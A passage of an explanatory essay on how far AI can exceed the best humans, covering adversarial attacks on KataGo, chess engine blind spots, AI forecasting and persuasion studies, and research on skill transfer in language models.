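| 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023, trained on the attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, trained on the attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, trained on newer attacks as well | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, against a different attacker | 65,536 | 42% |

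The defences made attacks harder but did not stop them, and the attacker that won 81 percent of its games was trained with less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the defender. Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring. In one that was not, KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason, and the rules then prevented it from recapturing. Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program with another type of neural network, to test whether the usual type caused the weakness, and it was vulnerable to the ring too.

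Wu's explanation, in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, is that such rings seldom appear when KataGo plays against itself, so it gets little training on them. Its training on ordinary groups of stones does not carry over to them well enough. The number of possible rings is also enormous, and training on some leaves weaknesses in others.

This closely resembles the brittleness of human experts. An AI that learned without a human brain or a human teacher developed the same kind of problem, which gives some support to the argument from human expertise. But people are much better at fixing this particular weakness. A beginner can learn to deal with the ring from a short explanation, while KataGo kept losing after training on many examples.

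### What Stockfish gets wrong

Chess engines also have blind spots. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* describes a blocked position in which White has extra pieces but no way to get through Black's defences. Black can move the king back and forth forever, and a beginner can see that the game will be a draw. Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White, and the engine Leela does no better. Stockfish corrects its evaluation only when its search reaches the point where the game is drawn by rule, after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

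Stockfish's developers could probably fix this, according to a comment on the post. They accept a change only if it helps the program win more test games, and such positions are so rare that the extra code has not been worth it. So the mistake is better evidence of what the developers were aiming for than of what a chess program could do.

Stockfish's weakness in blocked positions also matters much less than KataGo's weakness to the ring attack, which wins whole games of Go. A player who steers Stockfish into a blocked position can get a draw at best, and has to survive long enough to reach it.

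### What "superhuman" leaves out

A single rating cannot describe a program like KataGo, because who wins depends on the matchup, as in rock-paper-scissors. If an attacker wins 97 percent of its games against KataGo, the Elo formula puts the attacker about 600 points higher. But amateurs beat the attacker, and KataGo is far above the best professionals, who are far above those amateurs. The attacker would therefore have to be rated both well above KataGo and below an amateur.

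So KataGo is superhuman at Go in the sense that it would beat the best professionals in even games if they played normally, but it is not superhuman in every position or against every opponent. A machine that was superhuman in medicine might likewise diagnose patients better than the best doctors and still miss one rare illness that any student would recognise. That would do limited harm in a hospital, because patients do not choose their illnesses. A weakness like this would be more serious in a war or a burglary, where the other side can look for it and exploit it repeatedly.

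## Is there room above the best humans outside games?

There is room above the best humans in at least some work outside games, though in most fields nobody has measured how much. In written conversations, AI systems change people's minds more than champion debaters do. At forecasting world events, the best AI systems have only matched the best people, and it isn't clear how much better they can get.

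The margin claim, that machines can beat the best people only slightly in many important tasks, depends on what holds people back. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan lists three kinds of limit on human ability, with an example of each:

- computational limits, as in chess
- intrinsic limits, as in writing
- knowledge limits, as in medical research

He gives no more detail, but a few examples can illustrate the differences. Chess players run out of time to calculate, so a faster calculator beats them. Arithmetic is an even clearer case. According to the essay *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, a cheap smartphone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime. An intrinsic limit belongs to the task itself. A thank-you letter can only be so good, however clever its writer. A medical researcher faces a knowledge limit when judging whether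 a drug is safe, because thinking harder can't replace trying it on patients.

Narayanan argues that most tasks aren't like chess, so faster thinking would not take machines far beyond people. But a task can have several kinds of limit at once, and it may be hard to tell which one is holding people back. According to the essay on human weaknesses, AI often overtakes people when someone finds an unnatural way to do a task. Until then, the best human performance may look like the best possible.

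### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will "blow past" people in relatively few real-world tasks. They think that many other tasks have a high "irreducible error", which nobody can avoid because the outcome is partly random, and that people are already close to that limit.

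Their two examples are forecasting and persuasion. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They mean teams of people in particular, especially teams with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". They admit that the wording needs some care, since they have not decided how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as impatience, and they don't say how big a lead would be meaningful.

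AI Futures Project agrees that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to think the limit is at the human level. Someone looking for the limit of forecasting in 1980 would have pointed to professional pundits. In 2010 they would have pointed to superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, and in 2020 to teams of superforecasters. Each guess would have been too low. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the latest guess is also wrong, because a series of improvements can end. AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and may not have much room left for improvement.

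### How to score a forecast

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question,

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Lower scores are better.

For example, the day before the American Senate elections of November 2026, superforecasters gave the Democrat in Iowa, Josh Turek, a 52 percent chance of winning, while the betting site Polymarket had him at 43 percent. Turek won, so the superforecasters scored (0.52 − 1)², or 0.23, and Polymarket scored (0.43 − 1)², or 0.32, where lower is better. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives averages across 16 races of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, assuming a Democratic win in Alaska, where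 the race was still too close to call. A Republican win there would raise both scores and widen the gap.

The Iowa question alone accounted for about two-fifths of the superforecasters' lead. If Turek had lost, their lead would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004. Forecasters therefore need to answer many questions before anyone can tell who is better.

A forecaster can get a bad score through a mistake or through bad luck. If an event has a true probability p and a forecaster says q, then on average

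Brier score = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Suppose a bag contains seven red balls and three blue ones, and someone is about to draw one without looking. A forecaster who says there is a 90 percent chance of red will have an average squared error of (0.9 − 0.7)² + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.25. A forecaster who says 70 percent will average 0.21, which is the best anyone can do without looking. Of the first forecaster's 0.25, 0.21 comes from irreducible uncertainty and 0.04 from misjudging the odds.

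The margin claim means that the best human forecasters have almost no error left to remove. This is hard to check because nobody can directly measure the true probability of an election result. That probability also depends on what a forecaster could have known. A new poll might move it from 60 percent to 80 percent, so some uncertainty that looks irreducible may only reflect a lack of research.

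### AI draws level with superforecasters

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) describes a disagreement about when AI would match the best human forecasters. The election analyst Nate Silver had said it would take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen had said one or two. Cowen's guess now looks much better than Silver's.

The three work on ForecastBench, a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute uses to compare AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions are about data series, such as share prices. The other half come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and from similar websites.

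In July 2026 the institute announced its main result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, scored so close to the superforecasters that the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.41). The differences for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind could also have been chance, though less easily. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events.

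The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it compared people and machines on different questions and adjusted statistically for their difficulty. It warned that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and that the results fitted a tie better than a win for AI.

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gave the scores as they stood in the autumn. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index on which constant answers of 50 percent earn 50 points and perfect foresight earns 100:

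index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

The typical superforecaster scored 68.9 and the best AI system 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models with no special preparation scored just over 61.

We cannot tell from the index how close superforecasters are to the best achievable score, because two very different forecasters could score about 68.9 out of 100. In Harford's example, a forecaster gives a 68.9 percent chance to each of a list of events, all of which happen. If those events were certain all along, this forecaster could have done much better. A forecaster who gives an 89 percent chance to events that really do have an 89 percent chance of happening would get almost the same score, but could not have improved on it.

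### Objections to the comparison

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the announcement. The superforecasters had answered the questions once, in July 2024, working mostly alone and with little chance to update. Good Judgment says that discussion and updating are essential to how they normally work. In an earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, it estimated that about eight superforecasters had answered each question, while even a basic client job uses at least 16.

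Good Judgment has a stake in the answer, but this objection matters because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about teams. A machine that ties with people working alone has not yet matched a team. Many of the questions were also not geopolitical.

Another objection is that AI systems may be copying bettors' forecasts. For each market question, ForecastBench tells forecasters the current market price, which is roughly the probability that bettors give. When the institute tested the language model GPT-4.5, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices, and on 26 of 122 questions it repeated the price exactly. A model can get a decent score this way by relying on the bettors' judgement.

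Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, calculated in *The Copier Line* that copying the market price would score 70.9 on the market questions. ForecastBench's own test models scored 68.1 when they saw the price and 51.5 when they didn't, barely better than answering 50 percent every time. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests.

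Cassi's system, with 76.6, and the superforecasters, with 75.6, came closest to beating it. Copying alone can't explain either score, and the superforecasters had seen the prices too. But the superforecasters' score came from only 57 questions, so a one-point difference means very little.

The institute planned a fresh round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026, and Harford reported in October that it was still gathering human forecasts. Until it publishes the results, a better guide is a contest in which people and machines answer the same questions at the same time. The forecasting site Metaculus runs one between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score against the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

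| Season | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead in the summer was far too small to be statistically significant, but four of the ten individually beat every bot. That is more impressive because there were 274 bots, and a larger group has more chances to produce a lucky winner.

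These results support the ForecastBench finding without sharing its main weakness. They are also more trustworthy than results from testing AI on questions whose answers are already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that information about the outcome often leaks to the model in such tests.

### Why a tie does not settle the question

The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* says the predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already false or soon will be. That is premature for forecasting. A machine that starts out worse than people and keeps improving must match them at some point, whether it then stops improving or goes far beyond them, so both sides should have expected the recent tie.

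Future results will be more informative. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) calls Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction a great test case. If AI levels off at the standard of the best people, they may also be right about other skills, and if it keeps improving, they are probably wrong about those too. According to the post, we should have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two. The bots gained only one point from spring to summer, which might be the start of a plateau or just noise.

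In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks AI forecasters are not close to their ceiling, because they still have problems that developers can work on. He points out that they can't read some web pages that people can, and that they sometimes make mistakes with probability. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best people.

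De Neufville also suggests that people rely on judgement partly because a full analysis would take too long. An AI system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, and one such system read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia. If he is right, forecasting has computational as well as intrinsic limits, which makes it a little more like chess than Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

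Disagreement between people and machines would also be evidence of room above both. Suppose that a person gives an event a 60 percent chance, a machine gives it 80 percent, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10. A forecast of 70 percent, halfway between them, would score 0.09. If the event doesn't happen, the halfway forecast again beats their average by 0.01. In general,

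score of the halfway forecast = average of the two scores − (difference between the forecasts)² ÷ 4

So if a person and a machine are equally accurate over many questions but often disagree, a mixture of their forecasts will beat both, and neither can have reached the limit of accuracy. The gain may be small, though. If their forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, mixing them would reduce the score by 0.01, or about a tenth of the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. A team of people could also consult the machine and mix the forecasts themselves.

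Even if AI clearly led on ordinary forecasting questions, it might not lead on other kinds. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions.

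### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

Weather forecasting is unusual because scientists have estimated its limit from physics, without assuming that the best forecasters are near it. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed in the 1960s that tiny errors in measuring today's weather grow until they ruin the forecast. His work led to the usual estimate that nobody can predict the weather on a particular day more than about two weeks ahead.

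In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang and colleagues ran detailed computer models of the atmosphere from almost identical starting points and measured how quickly the results diverged. Useful forecasts at the time reached about ten days ahead. Cutting the errors in the starting measurements to a tenth of their size would extend that by up to five days.

Weather forecasting looks like the situation that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, with a real limit and not much room below it, except that computers are close to the limit rather than people. People with charts and barometers could seldom say much about the weather more than a few days ahead. Someone in 1940 who judged what was possible by the best human forecasts would have put the limit much too low.

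Even the two-week limit is uncertain. In 2025 Vonich and Hakim took GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, and adjusted its starting conditions until its forecasts matched the weather that followed. The forecasts then stayed useful for more than 30 days. This method can't predict future weather, because it requires knowing that weather in advance. The result might still mean that better measurements would improve forecasts more than scientists had thought. Or GraphCast may understate how fast small errors grow, a fault that Selz and Craig found in another AI weather model in 2023.

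### Bad experts and low ceilings

Other professions have no theory like Lorenz's to help estimate the ceiling, and how well their experts do may be a misleading guide to it. In a 1992 review of research on many kinds of expert, the psychologist James Shanteau listed astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants, and judges of livestock and soil among those who performed well. Those who performed badly included psychiatrists, court judges, parole officers, stockbrokers, intelligence analysts and astrologers. Nurses, doctors and auditors appeared on both lists because they did some parts of their work well and others badly.

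Shanteau thought the task explained much of the difference. The successful experts mostly judged things that stay the same, faced similar problems again and again, and found out when they were wrong. Many of the others had to predict human behaviour.

Daniel Kahneman, known for his research on errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who collected the story of the fire lieutenant, reached a similar conclusion in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They argued that people can trust an expert's intuition only if the situation contains regular clues to what will happen and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Kitchen fires meet both conditions, but the price of a single share fails the first because other investors have already acted on any obvious clue.

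An expert can therefore do badly because there is nothing to learn or because the feedback is poor. Astrologers have nothing to learn, since the planets don't predict whether a client will get married, and no machine could do better with the same horoscopes. A parole officer may have poor feedback. She hears about the released prisoners who commit another crime, but never learns which of those she kept inside would have stayed out of trouble. A machine could learn from the records of thousands of officers, although those records have the same gap.

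Political forecasting may suffer from both problems. Harford recalls that when the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' predictions, starting in the 1980s, the experts did barely better than random guessing. Tetlock later found "superforecasters" who were good at it, so the experts' failure had been a poor guide to how predictable politics is. But superforecasters have mostly answered questions about the next year or so, while many of the experts' predictions looked further ahead, so long-term political forecasts may still have a low ceiling.

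### Persuasion

Persuaders often get poor feedback too. A canvasser rarely finds out whether the person on the doorstep voted as promised. But unlike forecasters, human persuaders have already lost to AI by a clear margin, at least in writing.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz while chatting with a partner who tried to steer them towards a particular answer. The quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and the human partners earned money for persuading them. Quiz takers chose the suggested answer 67.5 percent of the time when the partner was the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 59.9 percent when it was a human. When the suggested answer was wrong, they chose it 45.7 percent of the time with Claude and 35.4 percent with a human. Claude's advantage faded as the quiz went on,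 perhaps because people noticed that its advice was unreliable.

The human persuaders in that experiment were ordinary members of the public. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against much stronger persuaders, including four world champion debaters. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

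| Persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place, but they still lost. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the persuasiveness of each of the 275 people separately, and none scored higher than the AI.

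The AI's lead seems to have come from speed. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short replies at a human pace, it only tied with the coached debaters. This fits the idea that people are close to the limit of what anyone can achieve in 50 words. But Narayanan and Kapoor argued that speed is irrelevant in most areas, and here it made a four-point difference.

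These results don't refute the prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interests. Agreeing with a policy requires no sacrifice. The quiz takers did lose money when they chose wrong answers, but they thought they were choosing right ones. In Hackenburg and colleagues' last experiment, AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. Those donors gave up real money, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that people often give to charity voluntarily. A stricter test would involve persuading people to do something they would seriously regret, which no ethics committee is likely to approve. The first good evidence may therefore come from crime figures on fraud.

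### Beyond the frontier of human knowledge

Lee, the journalist who distinguished the weak and strong theses about superintelligence, expected AI to level off near the frontier of human knowledge. This is plausible for a system that learns from human writing, which contains only what people already know.

A recent result in mathematics contradicts his view. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. It was one of the Millennium Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Alexander reports that in the summer the best human and AI forecasters had put the chance of AI solving one of these problems that year at only 5 percent. An AI system that could only repeat what people already knew would not have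 helped with the proof.

The proof is weaker evidence about how far AI can outperform the best people. A person worked on it with Claude, so it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them. People without AI were also not far behind, at least on this problem. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), the proof extends to the broader generalised Riemann hypothesis, and on the same day mathematicians announced a separate proof of that hypothesis, made without AI.

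Mathematics is also especially well suited to an AI system that lacks teachers. A computer can check a formal proof, step by step, as soon as it is written. An AI system can therefore try thousands of arguments, discard the ones that fail and learn from the rest, much as AlphaZero learned from the results of its own games. Most research has no such check. An AI system might propose a thousand promising cancer drugs in an afternoon, but finding out which of them worked would take years of trials.

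## Do language models carry skill from one field to another?

Language models carry some skill from one field to another, but how much depends on the model, the fields and the training method. Training a model on maths or puzzles can make its answers in other subjects better or worse. The gains tend to be largest in subjects that were probably common in its earlier training data, so the new training may mostly help it use what it had already learned.

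A language model learns in two main stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text on many subjects. During post-training, its developers improve how it answers questions and carries out tasks. Most experiments on transfer vary the second stage.

### What would count as far transfer

To show far transfer in a language model, researchers would have to train it in one field, such as maths, and test it in a distant field that its training had left out, such as medicine. They would also have to give the medical test to a copy without the maths training, since the model might already have been good at medicine.

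A model that does well in many fields may have trained in all of them, so its success is not evidence of transfer. Similarly, somebody who has passed exams in both law and medicine has probably studied both. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, is very good at GeoGuessr, a game where players work out where a street photo was taken. It may have applied general reasoning to what it knew about road signs and plants, but OpenAI could also easily have trained it on the game, since many photos online come with a location. Outsiders do not know what the training included.

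Even careful experiments can't cleanly test transfer to a new field, because pretraining covers almost every field. Researchers can leave medicine out of post-training, but the pretraining data already included medical text. The trials of chess lessons had a similar limitation, since the children had already been to school.

### Training on maths alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base model only on maths problems. They trained one copy with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. A larger Qwen model wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with the right final answer. They trained another copy with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to correct answers. The table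 gives average scores out of 100 on three groups of four tests.

| Tests | Before maths training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, medicine, coding and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions, common sense and spotting false claims | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints an average of 60.0 where the table has 51.0, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

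Both methods greatly improved the model's maths. Reinforcement learning also improved its average in the other two groups, while supervised fine-tuning more than halved its average in the last group, a clear case of negative transfer. Huan and colleagues found a similar contrast among more than 20 models that anyone can download. Supervised fine-tuning also changed the model's choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did. That makes sense because a model that copies another model's solutions also picks up its style, whereas reinforcement learning starts from the model's own answers.

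Much of the average gain came from the planning test, though, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 with reinforcement learning and to 68.6 with supervised fine-tuning. On the other three tests in that group, the average rose from 36.6 to 46.2 with reinforcement learning, but only to 37.5 with supervised fine-tuning. A model whose planning score rises sixfold after practising maths could probably already plan. It may have lost marks before for other reasons, such as stopping too early or giving its answer in the wrong form.

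Some of the losses could also come from a change in the form of the model's answers. After supervised fine-tuning, the model scored 2.3 on the test of spotting false claims, where guessing on the yes-or-no questions would score about 50. It had more likely stopped answering in the expected way than forgotten the facts.

An untrained copy of the model is a weak comparison, because training on something else might have had the same effect. A passive control group in a study of chess lessons has the same weakness.

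The results also depend on the model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen model and Google's Gemma on the same maths problems. Reinforcement learning made both better at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Supervised fine-tuning made Gemma worse at everything tested outside maths, while Qwen gained on some tests of knowledge and planning. The worked solutions used for fine-tuning came from a larger Qwen model, so they may have been easier for another Qwen model to imitate.

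### Four fields compared

A better comparison is a copy trained on a different subject. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small Qwen model, each on 5,000 problems from one of four fields. In the logic problems, the model had to work out which islanders were knights, who always tell the truth, and which were knaves, who always lie. The puzzle problems covered 36 other kinds of puzzle. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained on each test.

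| Trained on | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Practice with knights-and-knaves problems improved the model's maths almost as much as practice at maths did. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had seen so much maths in pretraining that almost any training in reasoning brought out what it knew. It had probably seen far fewer logic problems and puzzles, so it had to learn those skills directly. The copy trained on logic scored 97.7 percent on the logic test, while none of the other copies scored above 33 percent.

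The maths column looks like strong far transfer, while the logic and puzzle columns look more like the human results. If Yang and colleagues are right about pretraining, the logic and puzzle columns are the better guide to how a model will perform in a subject that its training data barely covered.

Learning a second subject sometimes damaged a model's performance on the first. A model trained on science scored 38.3 percent on the science test, but only 25.4 percent after further training on maths. People seldom forget one subject so quickly when they study another. The order mattered too, since a model trained on maths first and then science scored 40.8 percent on the science test.

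Mixing the subjects together avoided most of the damage. A single model trained on maths, science and logic together scored 80.4, 40.0 and 95.4 percent, respectively. Three separate models, each trained on one of the subjects, scored 82.8, 38.3 and 88.1 percent. The combined model was therefore slightly worse at maths and better at the other two. This counts slightly against the breadth claim, that no single system will be superhuman in nearly every field, but the test covered only three subjects and none of the scores shows superhuman skill.

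### From puzzles and games to maths

Some researchers have trained models on puzzles or games, hoping to improve the models' reasoning on other tasks. In one of the clearest experiments, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, 2026) post-trained a model on four kinds of grid puzzle and no maths problems. They tested it on 100 very hard maths problems and counted a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts was right.

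The original model solved 16 of the problems. After learning to imitate solutions to the puzzles, it solved 23, and after reinforcement learning on the puzzles, it solved 29. Another version, which received extra reward for correct solutions the model would not normally have produced, solved 36.

To find out what had carried over, Maniparambil and colleagues divided the model's reasoning into steps and labelled each one as, for example, a calculation, a check or a guess. Before the model imitated the puzzle solutions, its answers to the maths problems averaged about three steps, with almost no checking. Afterwards they averaged about 20, including four checks, and the model had also begun to try out guesses and turn back when they failed. This fits Thorndike and Woodworth's theory, since a habit such as checking can be an element that two tasks share.

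Ordinary reinforcement learning then led the model to calculate and check in longer chains, but also to guess 70 percent less often and backtrack 80 percent less often. The extra reward for unusual solutions restored much of the guessing and backtracking.

The model's knowledge of maths came from its earlier training, so the puzzles taught it to search and check rather than to do maths. However, the puzzle solutions it imitated came from a DeepSeek reasoning model that may have learned to search and check partly from maths, so the gains may not come from puzzles alone. This objection applies mainly to the first seven extra problems, because the later gains came from the model's own practice.

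Training on games gives a smaller benefit. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a Qwen model on 100 simple games, another on 100 maths problems and a third on 100 coding problems. They tested the copies on 3,100 reasoning problems of 31 kinds.

| Training | Score on the reasoning problems |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0% |
| Code | 59.0% |
| Maths | 62.3% |
| Games | 63.5% |

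Training on games raised the model's score on reasoning problems by 7.4 points compared with no training, but by only 1.2 points compared with training on maths (confidence interval 0.4 to 2.0). Effects also shrank in the human trials when researchers used active control groups. But learning magic tricks probably does nothing for a child's maths, whereas training on maths may have improved the model's reasoning. The small gap therefore suggests only that most of the benefit did not depend on games. Some of the reasoning problems were games, and the results on separate tests of competition maths and software repair were inconclusive.

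Gains that appear very quickly may also be weak evidence of transfer. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that was trained to predict how a computer would respond to typed commands and improved by 14.2 points on that task. It also became better at predicting the results of three activities that were not in that stage of training: software engineering work (by 11.5 points), web searches (11.8) and calls to other software tools (5.0). *Qwen-AgentWorld* attributes this to general knowledge of how actions have effects and how errors spread. Yet the gains appeared within the first ten steps of training, which seems very fast for a model to learn how the world works. It may have known most of this already and needed only to learn what the task was.

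Other work with games gives mixed results. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a small Qwen model won 45 percent of its matches at games it had not trained on, up from 15 percent, but the benefit varied between models. *Stratagem* (2026) warns that models rewarded only for winning can learn tricks that are useless outside the game. Rewarding abstract reasoning as well produced gains in maths and coding.

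### New skills or old ones?

Cheng and colleagues studied what maths training changes by comparing Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts at each question. The trained model used fewer strategies, an average of 2.7 per question compared with 3.2. In about one attempt in eight, it used a strategy that had not appeared in any of the original model's attempts at that question. On one coding problem, the original model compared every pair of items all 16 times, while the trained model usually used a faster search. But the original model might also have used these new strategies if it had made another hundred attempts.

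Their explanation separates choosing a strategy from carrying it out. In a simplified version of the theory, reinforcement learning makes a model drop every strategy except those that worked best in training. Among the strategies it keeps, its preferences stay the same. On a new problem,

chance of choosing a strategy that works = old chance of strategies that it kept and that work ÷ old chance of all the strategies it kept

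Suppose a model facing a coding problem tries every case 50 percent of the time, uses algebra 30 percent of the time and simulates the process 20 percent of the time. Maths training then removes simulation, without teaching the model any new strategy, and leaves the other two in the same proportion. The model now chooses algebra 37.5 percent of the time (30 ÷ 80), so it does better on problems that only algebra can solve. It can no longer solve problems that require simulation.

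The theory also helps to explain a puzzling result. After reinforcement learning, models often solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer when they had 1,024 attempts, because they had stopped trying some of the rarer methods. On a planning task that the original Qwen model found very hard, however, maths training raised both success rates, from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024.

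In Gick and Holyoak's experiment, most students knew a story about a fortress that would help them solve a problem about a tumour, but they didn't think of using it until they got a hint. Much of the transfer in language models looks like the effect of such a hint, which leads the model to use something it already knows. This can be very valuable because a model has read far more than any student, but it doesn't help when the model has never learned the relevant material.

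### Why benchmark scores rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, much as people do on mental tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, uses this pattern to give each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index assumes that

expected score on a benchmark = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Because every benchmark goes on the same scale, researchers can compare models that took different tests. OpenAI has a version of its own, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists among the contents of the safety report on its latest models.

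A single number does not fully describe a model's abilities. In 2025, Epoch AI looked for a second pattern in the scores and found one that mainly distinguished Anthropic's Claude models from other models. The Claude models were relatively good at long tasks with software tools, and relatively weak at advanced maths and understanding images.

The common factor is poor evidence of transfer, because developers usually improve models in every field at once. A new model tends to be trained with more computing power than the last one, and on more data about law, code and medicine. If a company had separate models for law and chemistry, and doubled the data and computing power for both every year, their scores would rise together almost perfectly, even if nothing the company did for law helped with chemistry. To detect transfer, the company would have to train a model on more data about law alone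 and test whether that model got better at chemistry.

A model can also lead its rivals in most fields and still be surprisingly uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on extremely hard maths problems and 72.6 percent on a test of using a computer. Percentages on different tests are hard to compare, but users notice the unevenness too. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems yet struggles to work out what the user wants.

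In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests, argues that current models do best where they already know a lot about the field and a computer can check their answers. Maths meets both conditions, but a computer can't check whether a model has worked out what someone meant by "make this report a bit friendlier". If skill spread easily between fields, practice at maths should have helped more with such requests.

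### A test of unfamiliar games

One way to avoid the problem of hidden training is to invent tasks that no model has seen. The ARC Prize Foundation did this with ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 small computer games, and has published only 25 of them. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. They get no instructions and have to work out both the rules and the aim. The designers avoided words, numbers and anything that resembled an existing game.

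The score depends on how many moves the player needs. For each level that an AI system completes,

score = (moves by a fairly good human ÷ moves by the AI)²

with a limit on how much it can gain by beating the human. If the human took 10 moves and the AI took 100, the AI scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more, so a system that matched the human on the first of five levels and then got stuck would score about 7 percent for that game.

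In March 2026 the best frontier model scored 0.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 and 100 percent, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Mowshowitz.

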